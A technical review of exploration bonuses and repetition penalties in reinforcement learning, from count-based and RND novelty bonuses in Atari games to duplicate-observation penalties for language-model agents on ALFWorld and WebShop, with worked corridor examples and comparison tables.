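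A bonus can also fade too fast. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, analysed the bonus β/(1 + n), which after 100 tries is about a tenth the size of β/√n. They proved that no bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√n can have a guarantee like Strehl and Littman's. In their counterexample, one lever gives a known, fixed reward and another gives random rewards with a slightly higher average. A few unlucky pulls can make the random lever look worse, and if its bonus has already faded, the agent never goes back to it. The agent then pulls the inferior lever over and over in an unrewarded loop. For a suitable version of this task, the agent has more than a 15% chance of remaining worse than optimal by a fixed margin on an unlimited number of steps. The boundary is at 1/√n because the error in an average of n random rewards shrinks at that rate.

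Kolter and Ng nevertheless recommend the bonus that fades faster, because they compare the agent with a different ideal, a Bayesian agent. This agent starts with beliefs about how the task might work and explores only when it expects the information to bring more reward than exploring gives up. If it has few steps left, it may reasonably give up on the random lever. Kolter and Ng showed that the number of steps on which an agent with their bonus falls more than ε short of that ideal grows with |S| rather than |S|².

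Neither result is much help in predicting how long a real agent will take. Strehl and Littman's expression comes to about 6 × 10¹⁴ steps for the corridor, which has six positions and two actions, with the prize rescaled to 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.5. Their proof also requires β to be more than 100 times the largest possible reward, whereas Taïga and colleagues got their best results from one pseudo-count bonus with β = 0.0005. There is no comparable theory for agents with neural networks, and Bahrpeyma lists as unresolved the relation between how fast a shaping reward changes and how stably the agent learns.

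### The noisy television

All these arguments assume that repetition makes a state familiar. The *noisy television* thought experiment describes a case where it does not. An agent that earns a bonus for failing to predict what it will see next finds a screen showing random static. It can never learn to predict the static, so the bonus does not fade and the agent has no reason to leave.

Suppose there is such a television at the start of the corridor, with no bonus from the designer. Under an exact count bonus with β = 1, watching earns 1 per step and 100 in total, because every picture is new to the agent. Finishing earns 9.61, plus a few novelty bonuses that fade. Under a prediction-error bonus, watching earns more than finishing if the static leaves an average bonus of more than about 0.096 per step. In both cases the agent can still get stuck in a loop, and the novelty bonus now rewards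 it for staying there.

Burda and colleagues saw something similar when they trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game set in a maze of rooms, where even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. They used *sticky actions*, meaning the game sometimes repeats the player's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. An agent with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen ended up going back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary it could not predict whether one more step would take it across, and training could not remove this error. Its average final score was 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus and 8,152 for one with RND. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in two other games, Private Eye and Pitfall!.

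"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" lists four reasons why a prediction may fail: the agent has seen too few similar cases, the outcome is random, the model cannot represent the answer, or training has not found the best model. Only the first indicates novelty. RND removes the second and third, because the target network always gives the same output for the same screen and the predictor can match it. RND may still be vulnerable to a television that keeps showing dissimilar pictures, because each one is unfamiliar.

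Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, explain the problem in terms of the value of information. Novelty bonuses don't distinguish information that helps the agent earn more reward from information that doesn't. Watching static may give the agent a lot of information, but none of it helps the agent earn more reward. Exploring an empty part of a maze is useful because it narrows down where the goal might be.

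### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues noticed that once an RND agent had collected all the game rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They called this "dancing with skulls" and suggested that it may happen because dangerous situations are difficult to reach, and so are rarer in the agent's past experience than safe ones.

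The bonus again gave the agent a new behaviour to repeat, though probably a less harmful one than watching the television. The dance began after the agent had taken the rewards it knew about, and the bonus for it should fade as near misses become familiar. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat both behaviours as cases in which the bonus changes the optimal policy in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*. That is true while the bonus lasts, but Burda and colleagues only observed the dancing and did not measure how long it continued or how many points the agent lost because of it.

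Burda and colleagues avoided another loop in the same experiments. They wanted the agent to take risks to find new things, so they let its novelty return continue after a "game over", since it could still find new things in the next game. If the return from game points had also continued, the agent could have collected a reward near the beginning, deliberately lost, and repeated this forever. They therefore had the network estimate the two returns separately and counted game points only until the end of each game.

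### Abandoned frontiers

A bonus can also fade before the agent has finished exploring the area it leads to. "Go-Explore: a New Approach for Hard-Exploration Problems" (2019) calls one version of this problem *detachment*. Suppose the starting position lies between two long corridors. The agent gets 300 steps into the left-hand one, and the bonuses along that route fade. Some random moves then take it into the right-hand corridor, where everything is new, and it spends many episodes there before reaching a dead end. The unexplored part of the left-hand corridor would still earn bonuses, but the agent has to cross 300 familiar positions to reach it. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 at that distance is worth about 0.05 at the start. A neural network that has trained for a long time on the right-hand corridor may also have lost what it learned about the left.

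In this case the bonus runs out without creating a new rewarded loop, and the agent may fall back into an unrewarded one among familiar states. MBIE-EB is less vulnerable because it keeps a complete map and recalculates the value of every untried action at every step, although discounting still shrinks the value of distant ones. Go-Explore stores promising states and returns to one of them before exploring further. Taïga and colleagues credit it with 400,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, far more than any bonus-based agent had scored. It is unclear how much of the difference came from preventing detachment, since Go-Explore also differs from those agents in other ways.

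Results from longer training are at least consistent with the diagnosis. When Taïga and colleagues extended training from 200 million to a billion game frames, scores on the hard exploration games mostly levelled off, and some fell. The researchers suggested that the agents had stopped making progress and their bonuses had collapsed. On Montezuma's Revenge, only RND benefited from the extra training.

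Novelty bonuses also do not lead agents to some goals. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, each key opens one door, and the final room is behind two of the doors. The player has to save two keys and forgo the immediate reward for using them. RND agents rarely found this strategy because the bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost points.

### Do the bonuses help in other games?

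These methods became famous through the game Montezuma's Revenge. The 2016 pseudo-count agent explored 15 rooms and scored 6,600 in its best game. Burda and colleagues' best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run visited all 24 and scored 17,500. The papers used different learning algorithms and amounts of training, so the scores do not show how much the bonus contributed.

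Taïga and colleagues added each bonus to Rainbow, a strong general-purpose learner, and kept everything else fixed. They trained each version for 200 million frames with sticky actions. They also tested two versions without a bonus: ε-greedy exploration alone, and Noisy Networks, which explores by adding random noise to the network's weights. The table gives average scores for five of their 60 games. The first three are hard exploration games and the last two are easier.

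| Game | ε-greedy only | Pseudo-counts | ICM | RND | Noisy Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 2,796 | 5,199 | 2,435 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,333 | 1,246 | 1,338 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,556 | 1,555 | 1,646 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 27,028 | 15,470 | 11,821 | 20,898 |
| Space Invaders | 4,172 | 2,229 | 4,936 | 3,232 | 9,719 |

Two of the bonuses raised the score on Montezuma's Revenge more than sixfold, but every bonus did worse than ε-greedy exploration on Gravitar. Across all 60 games, losses on some roughly cancelled the gains from bonuses on others, and only Noisy Networks brought a clear overall improvement. The bonuses helped no more on hard games than on easy ones. Taïga and colleagues had tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, as is standard, so they retuned two of them on five other games. The results outside those five were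 much the same.

They concluded that recent progress on Montezuma's Revenge might come more from better learning algorithms than from better bonuses. That is plausible for the differences between bonuses, since pseudo-counts from 2016 did about as well as RND. It does not explain the gap between 780 and 5,199, because both agents used the same learner.

Bonuses may have done poorly elsewhere because Rainbow already provides some of the same benefit. It stores past experience and trains more often on the parts it has most to learn from, so a rare event can have a large effect without any extra reward. The scores on Venture support this explanation. Burda and colleagues used a different learner, which scored 0 without a bonus and 1,859 with RND. Rainbow scored 1,592 with ε-greedy exploration alone, and RND added nothing. A bonus seems to help most when the learner would otherwise fail to find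 or use the reward.

The comparison may have understated RND's performance. In an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) acknowledged that they had used only the bonus formula and left out other techniques critical to RND's published results. Even with those techniques, RND did not clearly beat the same learner without a bonus on every game. In Burda and colleagues' own tests on six hard games, it was far ahead on Montezuma's Revenge, Venture and Private Eye, somewhat ahead on Gravitar, and about level on Solaris and Pitfall!.

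Prediction-error bonuses have also improved since ICM. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge with a novelty bonus as their only reward. The best scores during training averaged 5,147 with its own bonus, 2,306 with RND and 2.7 with ICM, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. These averages cover only three runs per method, and agents may not sustain their best scores. Burda and colleagues found that an agent driven by novelty alone stops collecting rewards once doing so becomes repetitive.

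RND remains hard to beat on this game. In their 2025 experiments, Forbes and colleagues found that none of the earlier methods for keeping a bonus from changing which policies are optimal outperformed plain RND there.

### Learning progress instead of surprise

The most direct answer to the noisy television is a *learning-progress* bonus, which rewards the agent for how much its predictions improve after it trains on new experience. If the prediction error on static stays at 1 after training, the bonus is zero. If the error in an unexplored room falls from 1 to 0.6, the bonus is 0.4. The idea goes back to the early 1990s, but Burda and colleagues considered that such methods required too much computation to use at scale, which was one of their reasons for developing RND.

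*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) revived the idea in a method called learning progress monitoring. Its Atari experiments included games with added randomness and used 128 random seeds, compared with the five runs that Taïga and colleagues used for each average. On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent began to score within 20 million steps, whereas RND needed 50 million. This result doesn't show which method would do better after the billions of frames that Burda and colleagues used.

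Rewarding learning progress removes the incentive to watch static, but if the model cannot yet learn anything from a difficult part of the task, the agent earns no bonus there and may leave too soon. In the corridor with the one-sided bonus, learning progress would work no better than a count-based bonus, because once the agent can predict the whole corridor, the learning-progress bonus is zero and each lap still earns 1.

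## Novelty within an episode and penalties for revisiting

A lifelong bonus fades because its counters run for the whole of training. If the program resets them at the start of every episode, the bonus doesn't fade from one episode to the next, and the same is true of a penalty for revisiting states. In its simplest form, an *episodic novelty bonus* gives the agent a fixed reward c for each step into a state it has not yet visited in the current episode. A *revisit penalty* subtracts c for each step into a state it has already visited in that episode. The starting state counts as visited.

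### A bonus for new states or a penalty for old ones

The two devices look like mirror images, but they differ by a constant. On a step into a new state, the bonus gives c and the penalty gives 0. On a step into a visited state, the bonus gives 0 and the penalty gives −c. The bonus therefore gives exactly c more on every step, and over an episode of L steps

total bonus − total penalty = c(1 + γ + … + γᴸ⁻¹) = c(1 − γᴸ) / (1 − γ)

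The right-hand side depends only on L. If every episode has the same length, the difference is the same for all policies, so the bonus and the penalty have the same optimal policies. If the agent can affect when the episode ends, the bonus is equivalent to a revisit penalty plus a reward of c for every step, so it favours longer episodes than the penalty does.

The wage matters a lot in the corridor with the designer's one-sided bonus. The table shows the returns for γ = 0.99 and c = 0.4.

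| Behaviour | One-sided bonus only | With episodic novelty bonus | With revisit penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| To and fro at the start, for ever | 50.25 | 50.65 | 10.65 |
| Four steps forward, then to and fro beside the goal | 51.73 | 53.31 | 13.31 |
| Straight to the goal | 14.51 | 16.47 | 14.51 |

The last two columns differ by 40 for the endless loops but by only 1.96 for the walk to the goal, so looping is optimal under the bonus and finishing is optimal under the penalty.

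The penalty works only if it is large enough. Stepping to and fro at the start brings one new position and then only revisits, so a penalty of c lowers the return by 99c. Going to the goal gives a higher return than this loop once c exceeds about 0.36. The loop beside the goal is better, so c must exceed about 0.39 to make it worse than finishing. At that point a lap still earns the agent about 0.21, but it delays the 11 points for finishing by two steps, which lowers their discounted value by about 0.22. A penalty of 0.5 would be enough at any discount factor, because the two penalties per lap then cancel the one-sided bonus of 1. The episodic bonus does not lower the loop's return. It can help only by making the goal more valuable as a new state, and for that c would have to exceed 38.75.

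An episodic bonus can also make the agent take pointless detours, and a revisit penalty can make it give up. Suppose the corridor without the one-sided bonus has an empty side room next to the last position before the goal. With an episodic bonus above about 0.2, the agent does better to visit the side room before finishing, and it would do the same for any number of such rooms. A revisit penalty never makes that detour worthwhile. But suppose the agent has to fetch a key 5 steps to the left of the start before collecting the prize 5 steps to the right, and a door beside the start ends the episode with no reward. If the program compares only positions, the walk back from the key to the start consists of five revisits. Once the penalty exceeds about 1.86, the optimal policy is to leave through the door.

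Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, describe two errors in imitation learning, where a program works out a reward from an expert's demonstrations. One common formula for that reward is never negative, which encourages the agent to prolong the episode by moving in loops. In their three-state example, the expert goes straight to the goal for a return of 0.77, while an agent that steps back once on the way earns 1.06. Another formula is never positive, which encourages the agent to end the episode early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that agents with such rewards failed to learn when an episode could end in several ways.

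*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a quick test for this bias. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns 1 in one version of the task and −1 in the other. Two implementations of the same imitation algorithm matched the expert when steps earned 1 but did worse than random when they earned −1. A third implementation succeeded only when steps earned −1.

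Even when every episode has the same length, an episodic bonus and a revisit penalty can affect learning differently. In the corridor without the one-sided bonus, even a small revisit penalty gets the agent whose estimates start at zero out of its loop, while an episodic bonus keeps it looping. The first step forward earns the bonus, so stepping back to where that step is available also looks good. The agent therefore never tries the second step forward.

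### Rewards that depend on the past

Both devices make the reward *history-dependent*, meaning that it depends on earlier steps as well as on the current state and action. Entering the third position in the corridor earns c the first time and nothing the second time. An agent that sees only its position cannot distinguish the two cases and can at best learn an average of the two rewards. The standard result that an optimal policy needs no memory no longer holds.

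The remedy is to give the agent the missing information. In the corridor, the furthest position it has reached is enough. On a map with many routes, a full record of which of n positions it has visited can have up to 2ⁿ values, so the agent has far more situations to learn about.

Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, tested whether this is worthwhile by adding the visit counts behind the bonus to the agent's input and leaving the bonus itself unchanged. In a maze where reaching the goal takes 75 coordinated actions, three of their learning algorithms came close to the best possible score only with the counts. The counts helped even the one with a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step and could in principle have learned to count visits itself.

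A novelty bonus does not always need memory of earlier episodes, as an early study of text games showed. In *Counting to Explore and Generalize in Text-based Games* (Yuan, Côté and colleagues, 2018), agents read room descriptions and typed two-word commands to find a coin at the far end of a chain of rooms. In the hard games, each room on the route also led to two dead ends. The study compared an episodic bonus of 1 for each new observation with a lifelong bonus that shrank with the cube root of the number of times an observation had been seen. Agents without a bonus failed even on simple games. The lifelong bonus helped somewhat on these but less on harder games, while the episodic bonus remained very helpful.

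Yuan and colleagues hoped that the episodic bonus would teach agents to use their memory, and recurrent networks helped during training. But on unseen hard games, an agent that knew only its current observation and its previous command performed almost perfectly. It backed out of dead ends and otherwise tried the exits in anticlockwise order. This rule needed no record of past rooms, but it worked only because the maps contained no circular routes.

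### When the episodic bonus helps

In *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023) compared the two kinds of novelty bonus. Their agents had to cross a series of rooms with lava walls to reach a goal. Each episode used one map from a set, and the researchers varied the size of the set. Both bonuses were based on how often the agent had visited each position. The table gives the average reward over five runs, where 1 is close to perfect.

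| Maps in the set | Lifelong bonus | Episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| A new map every episode | 0.00 | 0.87 |

With many maps, the lifelong bonus for a position runs out even though that position may be the goal on the next map. The episodic bonus resets each episode, so the agent keeps trying to cover the whole map.

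The episodic bonus fails where the agent cannot cover everything in one episode. Suppose several equally long corridors lead from the start, only one contains a prize, and an episode is just long enough to walk down one of them. Every corridor earns the same episodic bonus, so the agent has no reason to try a different one next time. A lifelong bonus shrinks in the corridors the agent has already tried, so the agent moves on to the others. On a fixed map of rooms and corridors with several dead ends, Henaff and colleagues measured an average reward of 0.96 with the lifelong bonus and 0.10 with the episodic one. *ELEMENT* (2024) describes the same pattern in a small maze, where agents with only an episodic reward followed routes that varied within an episode but were similar across episodes.

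Multiplying the two bonuses rewards the agent only for states that are new in the current episode, and rewards it more for those that are rare across all of training. The product scored 0.83 with a new map every episode and 0.91 on the fixed map. Adding the bonuses worked less well in further tests, probably because the lifelong bonus shrinks during training and the episodic bonus does not, so the episodic bonus eventually makes up most of the sum.

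All of this assumes that the program can recognise a state it has seen before. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022) reports that three earlier exploration methods failed on a grid task without their episodic counts, but also that such counts become meaningless when every state is unique. Its alternative, E3B, turns each state into a list of numbers φ(s) and measures how far that list differs from the earlier ones in the episode:

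bonus = φ(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s), where C = λI + Σ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ

The sum runs over the earlier states in the episode, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. If φ gives every state a separate coordinate, the bonus for a state the agent has already visited n times is 1/(n + λ). For other choices of φ, the bonus is smaller the more a state resembles earlier ones.

The bonus and the penalty also fail differently when the program cannot recognise repetition. An episodic bonus rewards the agent for watching the noisy television, just as a lifelong count bonus does. A revisit penalty never applies to the static, so the agent neither gains nor loses reward by watching it, and finishing the bonus-free corridor is still worth 9.61.

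### Penalising duplicate observations in language-model agents

In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied a revisit penalty to a language model. They trained it on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as cooling a mug and putting it in the coffee machine, and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Agents trained on such tasks often get stuck in unrewarded loops, repeating a failed command until they run out of steps or shuttling between the fridge and the microwave.

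The method keeps a memory of every distinct observation in the episode, starting with the first. After each action, Algorithm 1 in the paper does the following:

1. It checks whether the text of the new observation exactly matches one in the memory.
2. If it does, the step receives a penalty of −c and the memory stays the same.
3. If it does not, the step receives 0 and the observation joins the memory.

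The program adds the result to the task reward. Dupty and colleagues derive the rule from a more general one, which penalises any step that adds no information to the memory. If information is defined as the logarithm of the number of distinct observations, only a new observation increases it, so the general rule becomes the duplicate check.

The rule also discourages failed actions. In ALFWorld, any command that is impossible in the current situation returns the same text, "Nothing happens." The first failure in an episode is not penalised, because the text is new. Every later failure counts as a duplicate, even if the agent has never tried that command before. A penalty on repeated actions would miss failed commands that the agent is trying for the first time.

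Exact matching never penalises new text, but it can penalise a useful step. Suppose the agent finds the coffee machine empty while looking for a mug, and later returns with the mug. If the text on arrival is the same, the agent receives a penalty of c for returning, although the task requires it to return.

The size of c therefore matters. Dupty and colleagues set it to 1/40 of the reward for success. They built on the software and settings of *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), which introduced a training method called GiGPO and gave 10 points for success, so the penalty is 0.25 points per duplicate. A penalty of 1/10 made training unstable, while 1/100 gave no improvement over the baseline.

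The number of duplicates early in training may explain why the range is so narrow. At that stage, the agent without the penalty produced about 33 duplicates in a typical episode. With a weight of 1/10, the penalty for these would total 33 points, more than three times the reward for success. It would total about 8 points at 1/40 and about 3 at 1/100. The right weight probably depends on the length of the episodes and how much the agent repeats itself at the start. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, raises the same concern about most exploration rewards for language models, whose fixed weights may not carry over to other tasks or later stages of training.

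### Coverage and entropy

Dupty and colleagues prove two propositions that relate the penalty to the variety of what the agent sees. They measure variety by the entropy of the observations in an episode:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of steps on which observation i appeared. Entropy is zero if the agent sees the same observation at every step, and highest if it never sees the same one twice.

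Proposition 1 covers a single step, in which a new observation always raises the entropy, but a repeated observation k cannot raise it if k's share is already at least e⁻ᴴ. The proof of the second part works because entropy is a concave function of the shares. If shifting weight towards k does not raise the entropy at first, shifting more will not raise it either.

However, repeating a rare observation can raise the entropy. Suppose the agent has seen A four times and B once, so H is 0.50 (using natural logarithms) and e⁻ᴴ is 0.61. Seeing A again lowers H to 0.45, but seeing B again raises it to 0.64. Both repeats receive the same penalty, so the penalty does not simply reward entropy.

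Proposition 2 covers a whole episode. If the agent receives L observations, of which D are duplicates, it has seen L − D distinct ones. The penalties add up, without discounting, to

−cD = c(L − D) − cL

For a fixed L, minimising the penalty is therefore the same as maximising the number of distinct observations. The term −cL is the wage from the earlier comparison with its sign reversed, and it is why the proposition has to fix the length. The number of duplicates also limits the entropy:

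log L − ((D + 1)/L) log(D + 1) ≤ H ≤ log(L − D)

An ALFWorld episode that runs to its 50-step limit has 51 observations. Its entropy is between 1.84 and 3.04 if 30 of them are duplicates, and between 3.41 and 3.71 if 10 are.

If episode length can vary, the agent can also reduce the penalty by ending the episode sooner. This is harmless in ALFWorld, where the agent can only end an episode early by finishing the task. In WebShop, the agent can end the episode by buying the wrong product, so a large penalty could encourage hasty purchases.

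### Training with and without the penalty

The best evidence for the penalty is a controlled comparison on ALFWorld. Dupty and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, using the standard PPO algorithm. Both copies had the same settings, random seed and sequence of training games, but only one had the penalty. After 100 training steps, the researchers tested both on 128 episodes in familiar scenes and 128 in unseen ones.

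| Measure | Seen, no penalty | Seen, penalty | Unseen, no penalty | Unseen, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 39.1% | 57.8% | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Duplicate observations | 59.3% | 37.0% | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Duplicates in failed episodes | 72% | 56% | 72% | 57% |
| Visits to places already visited | 68.6% | 41.3% | 68.7% | 42.3% |
| Episodes in which the agent saw the target object | 76.6% | 87.5% | 64.8% | 85.9% |
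| Actions possible in the current situation | 68.0% | 82.4% | 67.8% | 81.9% |

Duplicates also fell among failed episodes, so more frequent success does not fully explain the drop. The difference in duplicates also appeared before the difference in success. After 50 training steps, the share of duplicates during training was 51.5% with the penalty and 66.1% without it, while both agents still succeeded in about 21% of training episodes. By step 100, success in training had risen to 49.3% with the penalty and 41.9% without it. This is probably because all failed episodes earn much the same reward without the penalty, whereas with it the agent can learn from failures that involved less repetition.

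Each setting had only one training run, so chance could account for part of the gap. In the GiGPO paper, PPO's final success on ALFWorld had a standard deviation of 3.1 points across three runs. A gap of about 18 points is large by comparison, though runs may vary more at this early stage.

The penalty worked even though the agent had little memory of the episode. The prompt shows the agent only its most recent observations and actions, two of each in the GiGPO settings, while the program checks for duplicates against the entire episode. The agent can see that it has just repeated a failed command, but not that it searched the same drawer ten steps ago. A longer history in the prompt might help it avoid those revisits too.

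### Comparison with other trained agents

Dupty and colleagues then trained the agent with the penalty for 300 steps, and it succeeded on 94.0% of ALFWorld tasks and 78.3% of WebShop tasks. However, they took the figures for most competing methods from earlier papers, which used different amounts of training, such as 150 iterations in the GiGPO paper. Newer methods reach similar scores with the same small model by improving *credit assignment*, working out which actions in an episode led to its success or failure.

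| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, from the GiGPO paper | 54.4% | 51.5% |
| GiGPO, original result | 86.7% | 65.0% |
| GiGPO with four steps of history | 93.3% | 73.2% |
| GraphGPO | 92.6% | 77.0% |
| MCGPO | 93.7% | 78.1% |
| HGPO with four steps of history | 94.9% | 78.1% |
| PPO with the revisit penalty | 94.0% | 78.3% |

*Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports the results for HGPO and for GiGPO with a longer history. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports those for GraphGPO and MCGPO. The test procedures differ somewhat, so gaps of a point or two mean little. The penalty brings a simple algorithm up to the level of more elaborate ones, but a longer history can do the same. When the HGPO researchers retrained GiGPO with four steps of history instead of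 two, its success rate on ALFWorld rose from 90.2% to 93.3%.

Dupty and colleagues also retrained GiGPO and tested it and the agent with the penalty on the same ALFWorld episodes. The agent with the penalty succeeded in 95.3% of episodes in familiar scenes and 94.5% in unseen ones, compared with 89.1% and 82.8% for GiGPO. It also searched more places and revisited fewer, but it was no better at choosing possible actions in familiar scenes (97.4%, compared with 98.0% for GiGPO). The two agents differ in learning algorithm as well as reward, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the penalty.

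The paper's most dramatic result is a drop in repetitive steps, which repeat an earlier action or observation. In ALFWorld, they made up 45.3% of steps for GiGPO and 11.5% for the agent with the penalty. The paper also reports duplicate rates of 16.7% for its retrained GiGPO and 8.7% for its own agent. This second measure is narrower because it excludes repeated actions, but that does not explain why GiGPO's episodes averaged 32.3 steps in one analysis and 14.7 in the other. Given this discrepancy, the smaller reduction, from 16.7% to 8.7%, is safer to quote.

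In WebShop, repetition fell only slightly, from 43.3% with GiGPO to 40.8% with the penalty, yet success was 13 points above GiGPO's published figure. Less looping therefore probably explains little of that gain. Longer training may explain some of it, but there is no WebShop run without the penalty to test this. The average episode was only slightly shorter, at 5.2 steps instead of 5.5, so there is no sign that the penalty led to many hasty purchases.

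Some of the remaining repetition may be a normal part of shopping. A buyer returns to the results page to compare products, and choosing a size may leave the text of the product page unchanged. *From History to State* (2026) uses more specific penalties for this or a similar reason: 0.08 for reopening a product and 0.10 for going to another page and straight back, compared with a reward of 3 for a correct purchase. It also gives the agent 0.15 for selecting a required option. Designing such a reward takes knowledge of the site, which the duplicate rule does not need.

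The duplicate rule needs text that repeats exactly. ALFWorld builds its observations from fixed templates, so the same situation produces the same words. If each observation included the current time, no two would match and the penalty would never apply. Dupty and colleagues suggest comparing meanings instead of exact text in such cases, but that requires a threshold for how similar two observations must be, and a poorly chosen one would penalise the agent for finding something new.

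## Penalties on repeated or frequent actions

A revisit penalty works only if the program can recognise a state the agent has seen before. Actions are easier to compare than states, because a game controller has only a few buttons and every press of A is the same action. An *action-repetition penalty* is a negative reward that depends on how often or how recently the agent took the same action. Its weakness is that many tasks require the agent to repeat an action several times.

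### Four definitions

The term "repetition penalty" covers at least four rules. In the formulas below, aₜ is the action at step t, oₜ₊₁ is the observation that follows it, and c is the size of the penalty.

A *streak penalty* depends on kₜ, the number of times in a row the agent has now taken the same action:

penalty = −c if kₜ ≥ K, otherwise 0

With K = 3, the penalty c applies to the third press in a row and every further press. *Towards General Computer Control with Hierarchical Agents and Multi-Level Action Spaces* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses K = 2 for an agent that operates desktop software.

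A *frequency penalty* depends on the action's share of the last W actions, or of all actions in the episode:

penalty = −c × (number of the last W actions equal to aₜ) / W

If the agent takes each action a in a fixed fraction pₐ of steps, the penalty averages about c Σ pₐ² per step. An agent that always takes the same action is penalised c per step, while one that uses seven actions equally often is penalised c/7. The rule therefore favours an even mix of actions, whether or not the task calls for one.

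A *pattern penalty* applies to short cycles. For the cycle A-B-A-B, the rule is

penalty = −c if aₜ = aₜ₋₂, aₜ₋₁ = aₜ₋₃ and aₜ ≠ aₜ₋₁, otherwise 0

A *same-result penalty* applies only when the same action brings the same result:

penalty = −c if the pair (aₜ, oₜ₊₁) has already occurred in the episode, otherwise 0

This is narrower than a revisit penalty, which applies to a repeated observation whatever action led to it.

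All four rules penalise the agent on the step where it repeats itself, which gives it more information than a single reward for the whole episode would. In *DeLoop* (2026), one language-model agent looped in 15.0% of runs with a penalty on each looping action, and in 47.3% with a single reward per episode.

As with a revisit penalty, the agent needs to see the relevant history, which for a streak penalty is just the last action and the length of the streak. *Improving RNA Secondary Structure Design using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes what can happen without that history. Its agent lost reward for returning to the same molecule many times, and its best design scored only about half as well as that of an agent without the penalty. The paper suggests that the agent could not tell that repetition was the problem, so it learned that the action itself was bad.

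### The same corridor under each rule

In the corridor, the goal is five steps forward, so the direct walk is a single streak, while stepping back and forth never uses the same action twice in a row. With K = 3 and no other shaping reward, the streak penalty applies to the last three steps to the goal and never to looping. Once c exceeds about 0.2, the optimal policy takes 11 steps to reach the goal instead of 5, because it steps back once after every two steps forward to keep each streak short. A frequency penalty has the same bias, since the direct walk uses only one action and the loop uses two equally often.

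The pattern penalty does catch the loop, but the agent can change its rhythm. In the corridor with the one-sided bonus, alternating forward and back earned 50.25. Two steps forward and two back, repeated for ever, earns

(1 + 0.99) / (1 − 0.99⁴) = 50.50

This cycle triggers neither the A-B-A-B rule nor a streak penalty with K = 3, and it yields slightly more reward than the loop the designer wanted to stop.

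The same-result penalty is harder to escape. The number of action-position pairs is finite, so any endless loop eventually incurs the penalty on every step, while the direct walk never does. Unlike a revisit penalty, it is also not incurred by an agent that fetches a key to the left of the start and walks back, because the return trip uses a different action and so every pair is new. To discourage a loop, the penalty must still outweigh the reward the loop earns.

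### Repetition that the task requires

The table compares how the four rules treat behaviour that a designer might want to allow. The streak penalty starts at the third repeat. The frequency penalty always applies, so the table gives its relative size.

| Behaviour | Streak | Frequency | Pattern | Same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping to and fro | No penalty | Moderate | Penalty | Penalty |
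| Holding a direction to cross a room | Penalty | High | No penalty | No penalty |
| Walking diagonally on a grid (up, right, up, right) | No penalty | Moderate | Penalty | No penalty |
| Polling a server that keeps answering "pending" | Penalty | High | No penalty, unless the agent waits between polls | Penalty |
| Retrying once after a passing fault | No penalty | Low | No penalty | No penalty if the retry works |
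| Pressing a button that responds only to the fifth press | Penalty | High | No penalty | Penalty |

The same-result rule fails with the server and the slow button because something changes that the agent cannot see. Dupty and colleagues justify their duplicate-observation penalty on the condition that a failed action leaves the state unchanged, in which case the agent loses no information by avoiding failed actions. The slow button breaks that condition because each press advances a hidden counter. The server's job moves forward while the agent waits, so asking again may be useful even if the last reply was identical to the one before.

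A streak penalty can be large enough to make the agent give up. Suppose a finished job is worth 10 and takes 30 polls. Ignoring discounting, a penalty of c for each poll from the third onwards adds up to 28c, so an agent that can only keep polling or quit does better to abandon the job once c exceeds about 0.36. If the agent can also run a harmless command, it can avoid the penalty by inserting that command between polls, which makes the behaviour longer but no more useful.

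Dong and colleagues gave their agent a "wait" action so that it could let pages load, but their reward subtracts one penalty for waiting and another for repeating the previous action. A slow page therefore lowers the agent's reward more than a fast one, although the agent cannot control how quickly pages load. They tested the effect of a bonus for runs of correct actions, but not of the repetition penalty.

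### Entropy bonuses and decoding penalties

Two other devices also make behaviour more varied, but neither is a penalty on repeated actions. An *entropy bonus* rewards the agent for choosing at random. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, give the standard form, which adds αH to the reward on each step, where

H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

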